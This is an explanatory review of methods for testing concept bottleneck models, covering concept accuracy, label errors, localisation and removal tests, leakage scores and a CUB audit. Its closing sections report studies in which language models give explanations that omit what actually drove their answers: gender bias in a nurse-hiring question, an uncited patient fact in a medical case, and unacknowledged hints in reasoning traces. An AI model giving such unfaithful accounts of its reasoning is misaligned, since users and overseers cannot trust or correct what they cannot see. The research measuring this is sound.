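All eight models look nearly perfect with the fitted predictor, but with the true rule their accuracy ranges from 100% to 4%, where guessing would give about 3%. The fitted predictor had learned to compensate for whatever the scores actually measured.

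Concept accuracy is a better guide than class accuracy, but it can also mislead. The model that got 70% of its concepts right had learned almost exactly the right directions. It probably gave the right concepts the highest scores but put the cut-off between "present" and "absent" in the wrong place. For the Grounding DINO model, concept accuracy overstated how well it detected concepts. An object has only one colour, so most colour concepts are absent from any image, and a model that rarely detects anything gets most labels right.

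### Concepts learned from other images

A post-hoc CBM often learns its concepts from a labelled collection, such as Broden, that is separate from the task's images. Striped cloth and a striped woodpecker look different, so a direction that separates one from its surroundings may not separate the other. In the Elements experiment, directions learned from abstract patterns gave the right label for 98% of such patterns but only 77% of the task's images.

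Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a check that needs no concept labels for the task's images. A researcher runs both collections through the network and trains a simple classifier, the discriminator, to tell from the activations which collection an image came from. If the discriminator's error rate is $\epsilon$, the distance between the collections is approximately

$$d \approx 2(1 - 2\epsilon)$$

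A discriminator that is wrong half the time cannot tell the collections apart, and $d$ is 0. One that is never wrong gives 2. A theorem about transferring models between datasets then limits the concept error on the task:

$$\text{error on task} \;\le\; \text{error on concept images} + \tfrac{1}{2}d + \text{two further terms}$$

One of the further terms depends on the number of images. The other is small if a single detector could do well on both collections. Schmalwasser and colleagues assume that one could, because the concept keeps its meaning.

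This limit is a weak guarantee. If the discriminator is wrong 10% of the time, $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ is 0.8, so the limit allows nearly any error rate. But $d$ is useful for comparing possible sources of concept images. Its correlation with the actual loss of accuracy was above 0.9 across pairs of the four Elements collections and above 0.85 for CUB and Broden, though those two collections offer only four combinations to compare.

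A high $d$ is a warning but does not prove that the concept is bad, because the discriminator may be separating the collections by their backgrounds or lighting, which a good "striped" direction would ignore.

### Labels that are wrong in the same way

Builders can avoid this mismatch by having a vision-language model label the task's own images, but these labels contain errors. *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tested whether CLIP can distinguish the presence of a part from its association with a class of object. It reports that CLIP often scored images without the concept above images with it, with failure rates of 40% to 50%, where a score unrelated to the concept would fail about half the time.

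The pattern of labelling errors matters more than their number. Imagine 200 photographs, of which 50 show a cloudy sky, 50 show a clear sky and 100 show the inside of a house. One labeller gets the "clouds" label wrong on a random quarter of the photographs. Another marks "clouds" whenever there is sky. Both make about 50 mistakes, but the second labeller's are all on photographs of clear sky.

| Photographs | True label | Average label, random errors | Average label, "clouds" whenever there is sky |
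|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy sky | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Clear sky | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Indoors | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

A model fitted to the randomly wrong labels learns to predict 0.75 for cloudy skies and 0.25 for everything else. These scores are less extreme than they should be but still on the correct side of 0.5. A model fitted to the other labels learns to predict 1 for every sky. Its "clouds" score detects sky, and training on more photographs labelled the same way would only make it better at detecting sky.

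For a linear concept layer trained to its optimum, Schmalwasser and colleagues derive a general condition. Training on the supplied labels leads to the same scores as training on the true ones if, for every activation $a_j$,

$$\text{average over images of } (\text{supplied label} - \text{true label}) \times a_j = 0$$

For an activation that equals 1 when there is sky and 0 otherwise, the random errors among the 100 sky photographs cancel because they add about as many "clouds" labels as they remove. The other labeller's 50 errors do not cancel, because they all have the same sign and all occur where the activation is 1. For an activation that detects clouds themselves, random errors do not strictly satisfy the condition, so the scores shrink towards the middle.

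The Elements results fit this account. When a quarter of the labels were wrong at random, the model still got 98% of its concepts right. CLIP's labels for the same images contained systematic errors, and the model trained on them got 56% right. Schmalwasser and colleagues also found that the errors vision-language models made when labelling CUB correlated with activations. The failure rates on Elements may be unusually high, because plain shapes on a white background are unlike the photographs these models learned from.

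They suggest using the average correlation between label errors and activations to choose a labeller. On Elements it was lowest for Grounding DINO, at 0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. These differences are tiny, and the Grounding DINO model got only 4% of classes right under the true rule. It seems safer to examine each concept separately, since Grounding DINO labelled "blue" and "triangle" perfectly but failed on other concepts. A builder who finds a consistent error can correct the labels and retrain.

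### Comparing scores with true labels

The obvious test of a concept score is to compare it with human labels for each image. Because most concepts are rare, average precision is a better measure than accuracy. It is high only if ranking all the images by score puts those that show the concept first. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 13 models on the 312 original CUB attributes, using instance-level labels. The best model had a mean average precision of 32.1 out of 100, although it identified species with 86.0% accuracy.

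Some of that low figure must come from errors in the workers' labels. *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes a similar case in another setting, where a vision-language model seemed unable to express a concept but the annotations turned out to be wrong. A low result is therefore a reason to check a sample of the labelled images before attributing the result to the model.

A high result can also be misleading, because other concepts may reveal the answer. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, give a mathematical version of this point. Suppose a model knows some concepts perfectly, and $s$ facts about them each indicate the value of another concept, with an error rate of at most $\alpha$. Each fact holds for at least a share $\beta$ of the images. Then there is a way to predict the other concept with an error of at most

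$$\alpha + (1 - \beta)^s$$

The second term is the chance that none of the facts holds, assuming they are independent. With ten facts that each hold for 30% of images and mislead 2% of the time, the limit is $0.02 + 0.7^{10}$, or about 5%. So a "tail colour" score could be about 95% accurate without using any pixels of the tail.

More varied training images make such shortcuts less reliable. Raman and colleagues trained models on different shares of the available concept combinations, then compared each model's scores for a concept across images with the same true value for that concept. The scores varied less the more combinations a model had trained on.

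### Finding where the evidence lies

A researcher can check whether a "tail" score depends on the tail by looking for the part of the image that supports the score. Early work did this by eye. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) mapped the evidence for each concept and concluded that concepts "do not correspond to anything semantically meaningful in input space".

Later studies measure the distance between the map's peak and the part the concept describes. Yan and colleagues draw a square 90 pixels wide around the peak, in an image 224 pixels wide. If the square touches the annotated region, the score counts as a hit. On CUB, where people marked points instead of regions, the square must contain the point.

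This rule is lenient because the square covers 16% of the image, so a peak placed at random would get a hit on CUB roughly 16% of the time. The twelve existing concept bottleneck models that Yan and colleagues tested got between 22% and 56%. A model can also get a hit when its peak falls on a neighbouring part, such as the chin when the concept is about lips.

Two model designs that compute a map for each concept did worse than every model with ordinary concept supervision on five of six datasets. A model can produce a map even if nothing in its training makes the map point to the right place.

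The location of the peak is also indirect evidence. In a deep network, the activations for one position can contain information from the whole image, so a peak on the tail may reflect information from the head. As with any heat map, the peak also doesn't show which property of the tail matters.

### Removing the feature

A more direct test is to remove the part and see whether the score falls. Raman and colleagues define a concept's local region as the smallest part of an image that is enough to determine whether the concept is present. They say that a model respects locality if changing the image outside this region does not affect the concept score.

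Their strictest measure searches outside the region for the change that moves the score most. They tried it on images of triangles and squares in which the shape at one position gave no information about the others. The models labelled every shape correctly, but in those with seven layers, changes outside the region could move a score by more than 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shallower models did better, and the number of layers mattered more than the number of weights. Neither penalising large weights nor training against such changes solved the problem without lowering accuracy. However, the search can find patterns that no camera would produce, so the result mainly shows how easily someone could fool the score.

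In real photographs, Raman and colleagues blacked out either the relevant part or the part belonging to an unrelated concept. The table shows the average change in the concept score.

| Dataset and model | Relevant part covered | Unrelated part covered |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, ordinary CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB, label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| CUB, CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| COCO (everyday scenes), ordinary CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
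| COCO, CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |

On CUB, covering the tail changed a tail concept's score barely more than covering another part did. Raman and colleagues see some promise in CEMs, which did better on the artificial shapes, but on birds the CEM's scores hardly changed whichever part they covered. A small change is a good sign only when the covered part is unrelated to the concept. Class-level labels probably contribute to this insensitivity, because they are the same whether or not a part is visible.

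The comparison with an unrelated part is essential when a score falls, because a black patch is unusual in a photograph and may change any score, and a large patch will change it more than a small one. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, set the pixels inside the concept's box to zero and recorded the fall, but removed nothing else for comparison. This test can show that a score doesn't respond, but a large fall would be hard to interpret without a control. According to Saralajew and colleagues, label-free CBMs kept 87% to 90% of their concept scores in this test.

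The choice of control can change the result. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the relevant part of the bird and compared the fall in the concept's score with the fall from blurring a random patch or an unrelated part. In their model that computes each score from a small patch, blurring the relevant part lowered the score by 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1. This was 0.355 more than for a random patch but only 0.153 more than for an unrelated part. Random patches are an easier comparison because many of them miss the bird. The smaller difference also fits their finding that the model's scores for wing and tail concepts depended largely on the head. For a CEM, whose scores run from 0 to 1, the fall was 0.034, which was 0.003 more than for an unrelated part.

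Yan and colleagues use the most careful controls of these studies. They fill the relevant region with the average colour of the rest of the image, then do the same to up to two shifted copies of the region. Each copy has nearly the same area as the original, does not overlap it and lies at least 95% inside the same object. They count how often filling the relevant region lowers the score more than filling the copies does on average. A score that responded equally to any damage would pass about half the time. On CUB, a CEM passed in 67.7% of cases.

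### Training a score to use the right region

If people have marked where each concept appears, a builder can use these regions in training as well as in testing. Yan and colleagues do this in EA-CBM, the evidence-aligned concept bottleneck model. The model divides the image into a 16-by-16 grid and computes a value for each concept at each position. A concept's score is the average of its values, and a linear label predictor turns the scores into a class. Because this map of values is part of the calculation, a user can see exactly how much each position adds to the score.

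During training, the marked regions enter through three additional objectives:

- **Matching.** The average activations inside a region marked "beak" must resemble the model's "beak" detector more than its detectors for other concepts.
- **Grounding.** The detector's values must be positive inside the region and negative outside. Both areas have equal weight, so a tiny region is not lost in a large background.
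- **Perturbation.** The model also processes copies of the image in which a blurred, noisy patch replaces either the region or a control area of the same object. The score has to fall for the region and stay about the same for the control.

After training, the model needs only the image. On six datasets with marked regions, it got more hits in the location test than any of the twelve other models. Its lead over the best of them ranged from 8.6 points on photographs of faces to 42.2 points on CUB, where it reached 98.4%. For regions that cover less than 1% of the image, it averaged 83.8% over five datasets, while three of the strongest alternatives got between 38.8% and 52.1%.

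EA-CBM also needs few marked regions. In one experiment, Yan and colleagues supplied concept labels and regions for only 5% of the training images and only class labels for the rest. On CUB, that meant 200 photographs for 200 species. EA-CBM still had a hit rate of 85.5% there, and on all six datasets it beat the best of the other models, which kept their usual supervision. This makes the method practical for a hospital that could ask a radiologist to mark 200 x-rays but not 4,000.

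Better localisation barely reduced class accuracy with the main network, a large version of CLIP. With an older, smaller version, EA-CBM classified CUB species with only 54.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for an ordinary linear classifier on the same network.

These gains are large, but the objectives closely resemble the tests. Grounding trains the map to be positive inside the marked region, and the location test finds the peak of that map. Perturbation trains the score to fall when the region is replaced, and the removal test measures that fall using a different replacement. Most of the other models had no marked regions in training. Yan and colleagues trained versions of EA-CBM with different objectives, and their results on CUB show how closely each objective is tied to its test.

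| Region objectives in training | Hits in the location test (%) | Removal tests passed (%) | Average precision of concepts | Species right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8 | 66.3 | 32.8 | 86.2 |
| Matching and grounding | 98.2 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 86.1 |
| Perturbation | 23.5 | 95.2 | 32.9 | 86.5 |
| All three | 98.4 | 96.1 | 32.0 | 85.9 |

Matching and grounding raised the hit rate from about chance to nearly 100%, but hardly increased how much the scores depended on the right region. Perturbation increased that dependence but did not raise the hit rate much. A model can therefore pass either test while failing the other, so reporting only one leaves out something important. Class accuracy is about the same in every row.

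Average precision is also about the same in every row, which suggests that training with the regions helped the model locate concepts but not recognize them. The experiment with 5% of the annotations supports this interpretation. On a dataset of building facades, EA-CBM got 67.9% of hits, but its average precision was only 47.2, compared with 81.5 when it had all the annotations.

Neither test can separate concepts that share a region. "Red belly" and "striped belly" have the same marked area, and covering the belly removes both the colour and the stripes. A "red belly" score that responded to any visible belly could pass both tests. To rule this out, a researcher would have to change one property and keep the rest, for instance by recolouring the belly without changing its shape or pattern. The "red belly" score should then fall, while the "striped belly" score should stay the same.

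## Checking that the decision rests on the named concepts

A "red belly" score can closely track red bellies without being the reason for the model's decision. In a concept bottleneck model (CBM) with a linear label predictor, multiplying the score by its weight for each class gives the amount it adds to that class. This shows that the decision depended on the score, but not that it depended on the concept, because the score may also contain other information that affects the decision.

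### Two kinds of leakage

Suppose that species A and species B both lack a curved beak. A model gives every photograph of A a "curved beak" score of 0.10 and every photograph of B a score of 0.20. Both scores mean "absent", so the model is always right about this concept. But the label predictor can compute $40 \times \text{score} - 6$, which is −2 for A and +2 for B, and answer "B" whenever the result is positive. An explanation based on the weights would cite a curved beak as evidence for B, although neither species has one.

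Leakage is this kind of surplus information, present in a concept's representation but not in its true label. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) describe two kinds of leakage. Information can leak into a concept from the class, as in the example, or from another concept. They illustrate the second kind with cancer diagnosis. A tumour's grade describes how aggressive it looks under a microscope, and its stage describes how far the cancer has spread. The two are correlated, but doctors define and assess them separately, so a "grade" score that partly reflects the stage could mislead them.

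Mutual information turns both kinds into numbers. The entropy $H(y)$ measures how uncertain the class $y$ is before anyone knows the concept. With two equally common species, it is 1 bit, the amount of information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. The mutual information between a concept $c$ and the class is the amount by which knowing $c$ reduces this uncertainty:

$$I(c;y) = H(y) - H(y \mid c)$$

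The true "curved beak" label is "absent" for both species, so it provides 0 bits about the class. The score settles which species it is, so it provides 1 bit. The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) of Parisini and colleagues is the difference, divided by the entropy of the class. With $s_i$ for the predicted score of concept $i$ and $t_i$ for its true label,

$$\text{CTL}_i = \frac{I(s_i; y) - I(t_i; y)}{H(y)}$$

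In the example it is 1, the maximum. A negative difference would mean that the score is less informative than the label. This indicates a poor detector rather than leakage, so it counts as zero.

The interconcept leakage score (ICL) compares two concepts. It uses their mutual information, scaled by the entropy of each:

$$R(a,b) = \frac{I(a;b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}$$

The ICL is the amount by which the two scores are more closely related than the two true labels, and a negative difference again counts as zero:

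$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = R(s_i, s_j) - R(t_i, t_j)$$

Suppose that half of all birds have curved beaks and that, with either kind of beak, half have black wings. The true labels therefore provide no information about each other. The "black wing" score is 0.9 for birds with black wings and 0.1 for the rest. The "curved beak" score is 0.1 or 0.2 for straight beaks and 0.8 or 0.9 for curved ones. Birds with black wings get the higher value in each pair. The four values are equally common, so the "curved beak" score has 2 bits of entropy, and one of these bits is about the wings. The ICL is therefore $1/\sqrt{2 \times 1}$, or about 0.71.

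Leakage can be severe even in a CBM that predicts every concept and class correctly. Parisini and colleagues trained two such CBMs on artificial images of coloured shapes, then gave their label predictors the true concept labels instead of the predicted scores. One label predictor was as accurate as one trained on true labels, but the other fell 67 points short because it had learned to depend on information in the scores that the labels do not contain. This second model also had the higher leakage scores. Across six artificial datasets, the correlation between CTL and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.54 to 0.84 and was statistically significant in five.

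On photographs, the measures have two limitations. Each considers a single concept or a single pair, so it can miss information that appears only when several scores are combined. They also use the supplied labels as the standard. With class-level labels, a model can compute its "tail" score entirely from the bird's head and still match the labels perfectly. The score's CTL would then be zero, so a leakage score can be low even when a concept score does not measure the named concept at all.

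### Why training produces it

Leakage helps a model during training because the extra information makes the class easier to predict. Parisini and colleagues examined what encourages it. The most obvious cause is giving the concept labels too little weight in joint training. Raising the weight reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and at very high weights the models sometimes failed to learn the classes.

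Scores leak more when they can express more than the labels. A yes-or-no label needs only two values, a probability can take any value from 0 to 1, and some models pass on scores with no limits. In these experiments, the unlimited scores leaked more than the probabilities, except when the concept labels had very little weight and both leaked heavily.

An incomplete concept set also tends to increase leakage. When Parisini and colleagues removed about a third of the concepts, leakage rose in eight of nine comparisons. A label predictor that was too simple for the task increased leakage in seven of nine. With such a predictor, joint training tends to distort the concept scores until a weighted sum of them can represent a rule such as "a red belly or a black wing, but not both". The resulting table of contributions is easy to read, but its numbers no longer mean quite what the concept names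 suggest.

Concept embedding models (CEMs), which pass on a vector for each concept, have the most room for surplus information. Parisini and colleagues found that a CEM's vectors always grouped by class as well as by concept, whatever the training settings. Giving the concept labels more weight in training made each vector more informative about its own concept, but also about the other concepts, even on data where the true concepts were almost unrelated. They conclude that CEMs are not interpretable. That is a fair description of the step from the vectors to the class, but it seems too strong for the probabilities that a CEM displays, which may well be accurate.

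### Rounding and shuffling

Estimating mutual information takes some care. One simpler test is to round every score to 0 or 1 and measure how much class accuracy falls. Rounding turns 0.10 and 0.20 into the same number, so the label predictor can no longer distinguish A from B. A fall in accuracy doesn't prove leakage, because a score of 0.6 may accurately describe a faintly red belly. Leakage is also possible when accuracy doesn't fall. Under class-level labels, each species in CUB has its own combination of zeros and ones, so the rounded scores alone can still identify the species.

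Park's test removes the meaning of the concepts by shuffling their labels among the images before training, so that a photograph of a rose might get the labels of a lorry. A model whose decisions rest on the named concepts should then do no better than guessing, which on CIFAR-100 means 1% accuracy. A hard CBM, which passes on only zeros and ones, got 1.0%. A label-free CBM got 65.3%, about the same as with the correct labels (64.8%).

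The label-free model passes continuous scores to a linear label predictor, which can recover the class from them whatever they measure, as it can from random projections. Park had to switch off a filter that would otherwise have rejected every shuffled concept, so in practice a builder would probably notice that something was wrong. The test shows what a design makes possible, but not how much a particular trained model relies on it. A hard CBM that reads tail colour from the head would pass the test, because shuffling also breaks the connection between head and tail colour.

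### Penalising leakage during training

If leakage can be measured, training can penalise it. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, do this with a smooth version of CTL. Training works by small adjustments, so it needs a penalty that changes smoothly with the scores, and sorting scores into bins and counting them doesn't provide one. Instead, they put a small bell curve around each score and add up the curves. This gives a smooth estimate $\hat{p}$ of how common any score is, both overall and within each class. For $N$ inputs with scores $s_n$ and classes $y_n$, the estimated mutual information is

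$$\hat{I}(s;y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \log \frac{\hat{p}(s_n \mid y_n)}{\hat{p}(s_n)}$$

In the example with two species, a score near 0.20 is twice as common among photographs of B as among all photographs. The ratio is 2, and its logarithm to base 2 is the 1 bit of leaked information. The penalty for each concept is

$$\left(\frac{\hat{I}(\text{score};y) - \hat{I}(\text{label};y)}{H(y)}\right)^2$$

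Because of the square, a score that contains less information about the class than its label also incurs a penalty. The penalty starts at zero and grows during training, so it doesn't interfere while the model is first learning the concepts.

Moreau and colleagues tested the method on news articles with photographs, which a model sorted into sports, music, food and technology using 195 concepts. Early in training, the "athletic performance" score was correctly highest for sports. But it also differed between the other three categories, although food articles are no more about athletics than music articles are. Later in training, as the penalty took effect and the concept scores became more accurate, the scores for those three categories became nearly the same. On this dataset, the penalty reduced average task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075 and lowered accuracy by about 0.2 points (from 98.18%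 to 97.97%). Leakage between concepts also fell, although the penalty doesn't target it.

The results on birds are less impressive. On 15 species from CUB, the method's leakage score with the smaller of two networks was 0.026, against 0.029 for the best alternative. With the larger network it was 0.045, worse than the 0.025 of a CBM with two independently trained parts. The method was much more accurate than that CBM, at 85.3% against 72.3%, so it may still be the better compromise. But Moreau and colleagues describe a large lead in leakage on every dataset, which their own table does not support. The concept labels also came from models that measure the similarity between phrases and inputs, and the penalty only removes information beyond those labels. If the labels for "athletic performance" are wrong in a way that depends on the category, the penalty will not remove the error.

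### Where accuracy on bird photographs comes from

In October 2026, Saralajew and colleagues published an audit of how CBMs and CEMs reach their accuracy on CUB. They started from the gap between the 37.5% of birds that classifiers identified from the workers' labels alone and the 70% or more reported for widely used models. The extra accuracy could come from information that bypasses the visible scores, or from scores that contain more information about the species than the named features justify.

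To look for a bypass, they fitted a simple linear classifier to the visible concept scores of trained models alone. If a model decides through these scores, the simple classifier should do about as well as the model. They also fitted one to the rounded scores and, for the CEM, one to its internal vectors. The table gives the percentage of birds each identified.

| Model and concept labels | The model itself | From its scores | From rounded scores | From its vectors |
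|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, instance-level | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 68.6 |
| CEM, class-level | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 75.0 |
| CBM, instance-level | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 | – |
| CBM, class-level | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 | – |

With instance-level labels, the CEM was 15.3 points more accurate than its visible scores could support; with class-level labels, the gap was 7.2 points. The last column shows that the vectors contained the information missing from the scores, and that the simple classifier could find it.

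The CBM's gaps of 1.0 and 3.6 points are harder to interpret, because the label predictor of an ordinary CBM receives only the concept scores, so no information should bypass them. Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap may arise because the model's label predictor was trained together with the rest of the network, while their classifier was fitted afterwards. If so, the method's margin of error is a few points. The CEM's gap with instance-level labels is far outside that margin, but its gap with class-level labels is only about twice the CBM's.

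With instance-level labels, rounding the CEM's scores to zero or one lowered accuracy by 13.5 points, to 38.8%, which is close to the accuracy that the workers' own labels support. Much of the information about the species was therefore in the exact values of the scores. Some of that information may be legitimate, since a belly can be more or less red. With class-level labels, rounding barely lowered accuracy, because the combination of zeros and ones already identified the species.

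### What the scores take from the rest of the bird

The audit then examined how information about the species gets into the scores. Saralajew and colleagues built several versions of one model, trained them on concept labels alone and fitted a linear classifier to the resulting scores, so no information could bypass the scores. The versions differed mainly in how much of the photograph could influence each score. In the least restricted version, most or all of the image could. In the others, each score came from a single square patch of an image 224 pixels wide.

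| Area behind each score | Concepts right (%) | Species identified from the scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| Patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| Patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| Patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2 | 15.9 |

Going from the whole image to 33-pixel patches lowered species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only 5. So most of the information about species in the unrestricted scores came from outside a local patch. Small patches also make concepts harder to recognise, since a nine-pixel patch can't show the shape of a wing, so part of the drop comes from poorer recognition. Changing the patch size also meant changing the network, which may have had other effects.

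Saralajew and colleagues point out that 43% is close to the 37.5% that the workers' labels support, but the 43% comes from a model trained on class-level labels and the 37.5% from instance-level labels. When they trained the patch model on instance-level labels, its scores supported only 25.2%. They treat 37% as the middle of a rough band, not as a ceiling, because the workers' labels are noisy. A model that gets 50% may therefore still be relying on the named concepts, but 70% needs an explanation.

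The size of the activations is another possible route. A standard concept score is a product of two lists of numbers, so it grows when the activations are large, whether or not they match the concept. In a standard CBM, the overall size of the activations correlated at 0.575 with the number of concepts whose scores were at their limit. When Saralajew and colleagues removed all differences in size, concept accuracy barely changed (82.8% to 81.6%), but species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%. Every version in their main comparison ignores size. They also did not test every combination of the other factors, so we can't tell from the audit exactly how much each cause contributed to the additional accuracy.

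Because each score is restricted to a patch, it can be traced to that patch. Saralajew and colleagues checked how often the patch lay within about 34 pixels of the marked position of the body part that the concept describes. They counted only photographs in which the part was visible and the model had correctly found the concept.

| Part that the concept describes | Class-level labels (%) | Instance-level labels (%) |
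|---|---|---|
| Head or beak | 80 | 59 |
| Body | 18 | 46 |
| Wing | 21 | 39 |
| Tail | 1 | 8 |
| Leg | 3 | 4 |

With class-level labels, the scores for body, wing and tail concepts came mostly from the bird's head. We would expect this if the model was learning to recognise species, because the head is often a bird's most distinctive part. Instance-level labels reduced this reliance on the head, but the model still located tails and legs almost as badly as before.

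Blurring parts of the bird led to the same conclusion. Blurring a part of the head lowered the scores of the concepts describing that part by an average of 0.755, on a scale from −1 to 1, and changed the predicted species in 49.4% of cases. For parts elsewhere on the bird, the scores fell by only 0.135 on average, and the predicted species changed in 13.9% of cases. So even though a patch model has no bypass and its predictions do depend on its "tail" score, the explanation "because of its tail" is still wrong.

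The CEM failed in a different way. Blurring the relevant part hardly changed its visible scores but changed its predicted species in 19.4% of cases. In those cases, a user comparing the scores before and after the blurring would have found almost no reason for the new prediction.

These results come from one dataset with unusually poor labels. The CEM and the patch model also used different networks and differently cropped photographs, so their figures are not directly comparable. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage may be harmless when the concept set is incomplete. They ask only that researchers find out where additional accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. This seems reasonable, and fitting a linear classifier to a model's concept scores takes very little work.

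### When a language model explains its own answer

A language model that explains its answers does so in text and has no layer of concept scores to examine. For many commercial models, outsiders cannot inspect the activations either. But anyone can change the question and see whether the answer changes. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) builds a measure of faithfulness on this idea.

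Matton and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 a hundred times which of two applicants was more qualified for a job as a nurse. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man, highly intelligent and compassionate. Candidate B was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was excellent at solving problems. The researchers then swapped the candidates' genders, left everything else the same and asked another hundred times.

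| | Original question | Genders swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Chose candidate A | 26% (man) | 70% (woman) |
| Chose candidate B | 74% (woman) | 30% (man) |
| Explanation cited traits or skills | 85% | 83% |
| Explanation cited age | 62% | 72% |
| Explanation cited gender | 0% | 0% |

If the answers had depended only on age, traits and skills, the model would have kept preferring candidate B after the swap. But it preferred the woman both times, and none of the 200 explanations mentioned gender. In one explanation, the model used age to favour the younger woman, citing her energy and stamina. In another, after the swap, it used age to favour the older woman, citing her experience. Each argument is plausible by itself, but together they look like reasons found for a choice that gender had already influenced.

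The measure compares two numbers for each concept in a question. The *causal effect* is how much the distribution of answers changes when only that concept changes. Matton and colleagues calculate it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the possible edits. If $P(y)$ is the share of answers $y$ to the original question and $P'(y)$ the share after an edit, the divergence is

$$D(P' \,\|\, P) = \sum_y P'(y)\, \ln \frac{P'(y)}{P(y)}$$

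The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same. For the nurses it is $0.70 \ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 \ln(0.30/0.74)$, or about 0.42. The *explanation-implied effect* is the share of explanations, for the original and edited questions together, that present the concept as a reason. For gender it is 0. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across all the concepts in the question. It is high if influential concepts appear often as reasons in the explanations and unimportant ones rarely do.

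In the full method, a second language model lists the concepts, writes the edited questions and judges which concepts each explanation cites. Because fifty answers per question are too few to estimate each effect precisely, Matton and colleagues fit a single statistical model to all the questions, assuming that similar concepts, such as gender in two different questions, have effects of similar size.

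They applied it to three language models and two tasks. The first task asks which of two people fits a description when there isn't enough information to decide. Turpin and colleagues had adapted these questions in 2023 to bring out hidden social bias. The second task uses patient descriptions from medical licensing exams. Each result comes from 30 questions, and the brackets give 90% intervals.

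| Model | Social bias | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The oldest and weakest model scored highest on both tasks, but the intervals overlap so much that the order may be due to chance. The results for individual questions are more informative. In one example, a rich man and a low-income man both signed up to help with a bake sale. The low-income man asked for help with the measurements while the rich man double-checked the oven temperature, and the question is who is generally incompetent.

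| Concept | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.03 | 100% | 0.37 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0% | 0.04 | 2% |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0% | 0.28 | 2% |

GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing, which hardly affected its answer, and never cited their wealth, which affected it greatly. Its faithfulness score for this question was −0.34. This was partly due to caution. Both GPT models nearly always answered that the question could not be decided, and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. The actions were just as ambiguous when Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, but both models then often chose the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had apparently triggered training against biased answers, and the explanations left this out.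 GPT-3.5 also showed bias, as it was more than twice as likely to call the man who asked for help incompetent when he was rich.

GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on this question, so a high score can coexist with a hidden bias. The score also reflects whether an explanation cites a concept, but not whether it correctly states which answer the concept favours. And because the score is a correlation, it doesn't reflect the overall size of the effects. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all three concepts had effects of about 0.03, too small to matter, but the model still scored 0.45, with an interval from −0.18 to 1.00. The lists of effects and citations are more useful than the score that summarises them.

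The medical results matter more in practice. One question described a young woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice and refused food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's choice of treatment (0.32), but Claude's explanations never cited it. They nearly always cited her vital signs (0.07) and her refusal of treatment (0.10). A doctor checking the cited facts would find them all in the patient's record and have no reason to suspect that another fact had mattered more.

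### Newer models and other tests

All three of these models are out of date, and newer measurements use different tests. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) removes or changes the visual features that a vision-language model cites in its explanation, then asks the model the same question again. Four open models, including two versions of Qwen3-VL, had faithfulness scores of 0.44 to 0.51 with yes-or-no grading and 0.52 to 0.57 with graded marks, where higher is better. The test can show that a cited feature had no influence, but because it starts from the cited features, it can't find an influence that the explanation omits, like gender in the nurse example.

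In another test, a language model edits a text to change its own answer, and the explanation counts as faithful if the answer does change. According to *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), larger models are better at this, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. This seems to reverse the ranking that Matton and colleagues found, but the tasks differ. A capable model can often work out which edit would change the correct answer. If it also tends to answer correctly, it can pass the test without any knowledge of its own workings. The test would be more convincing on questions that the model gets wrong.

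Reasoning models write out their steps before they answer, and researchers often test them by adding a hint that points to a particular answer. They select the cases in which the hint influenced the model and check whether the written reasoning acknowledges it. In *Lie to Me* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of such cases, whereas an earlier study by Chen and colleagues found 39%. Even at the higher rate, about a quarter of the influenced answers came with no mention of the hint. The newer hints were more explicit, the judge accepted a wider range of statements as acknowledgement, and the model may have changed between the studies. A 36-point difference from such causes suggests that nobody should quote a rate for a model without describing the test.

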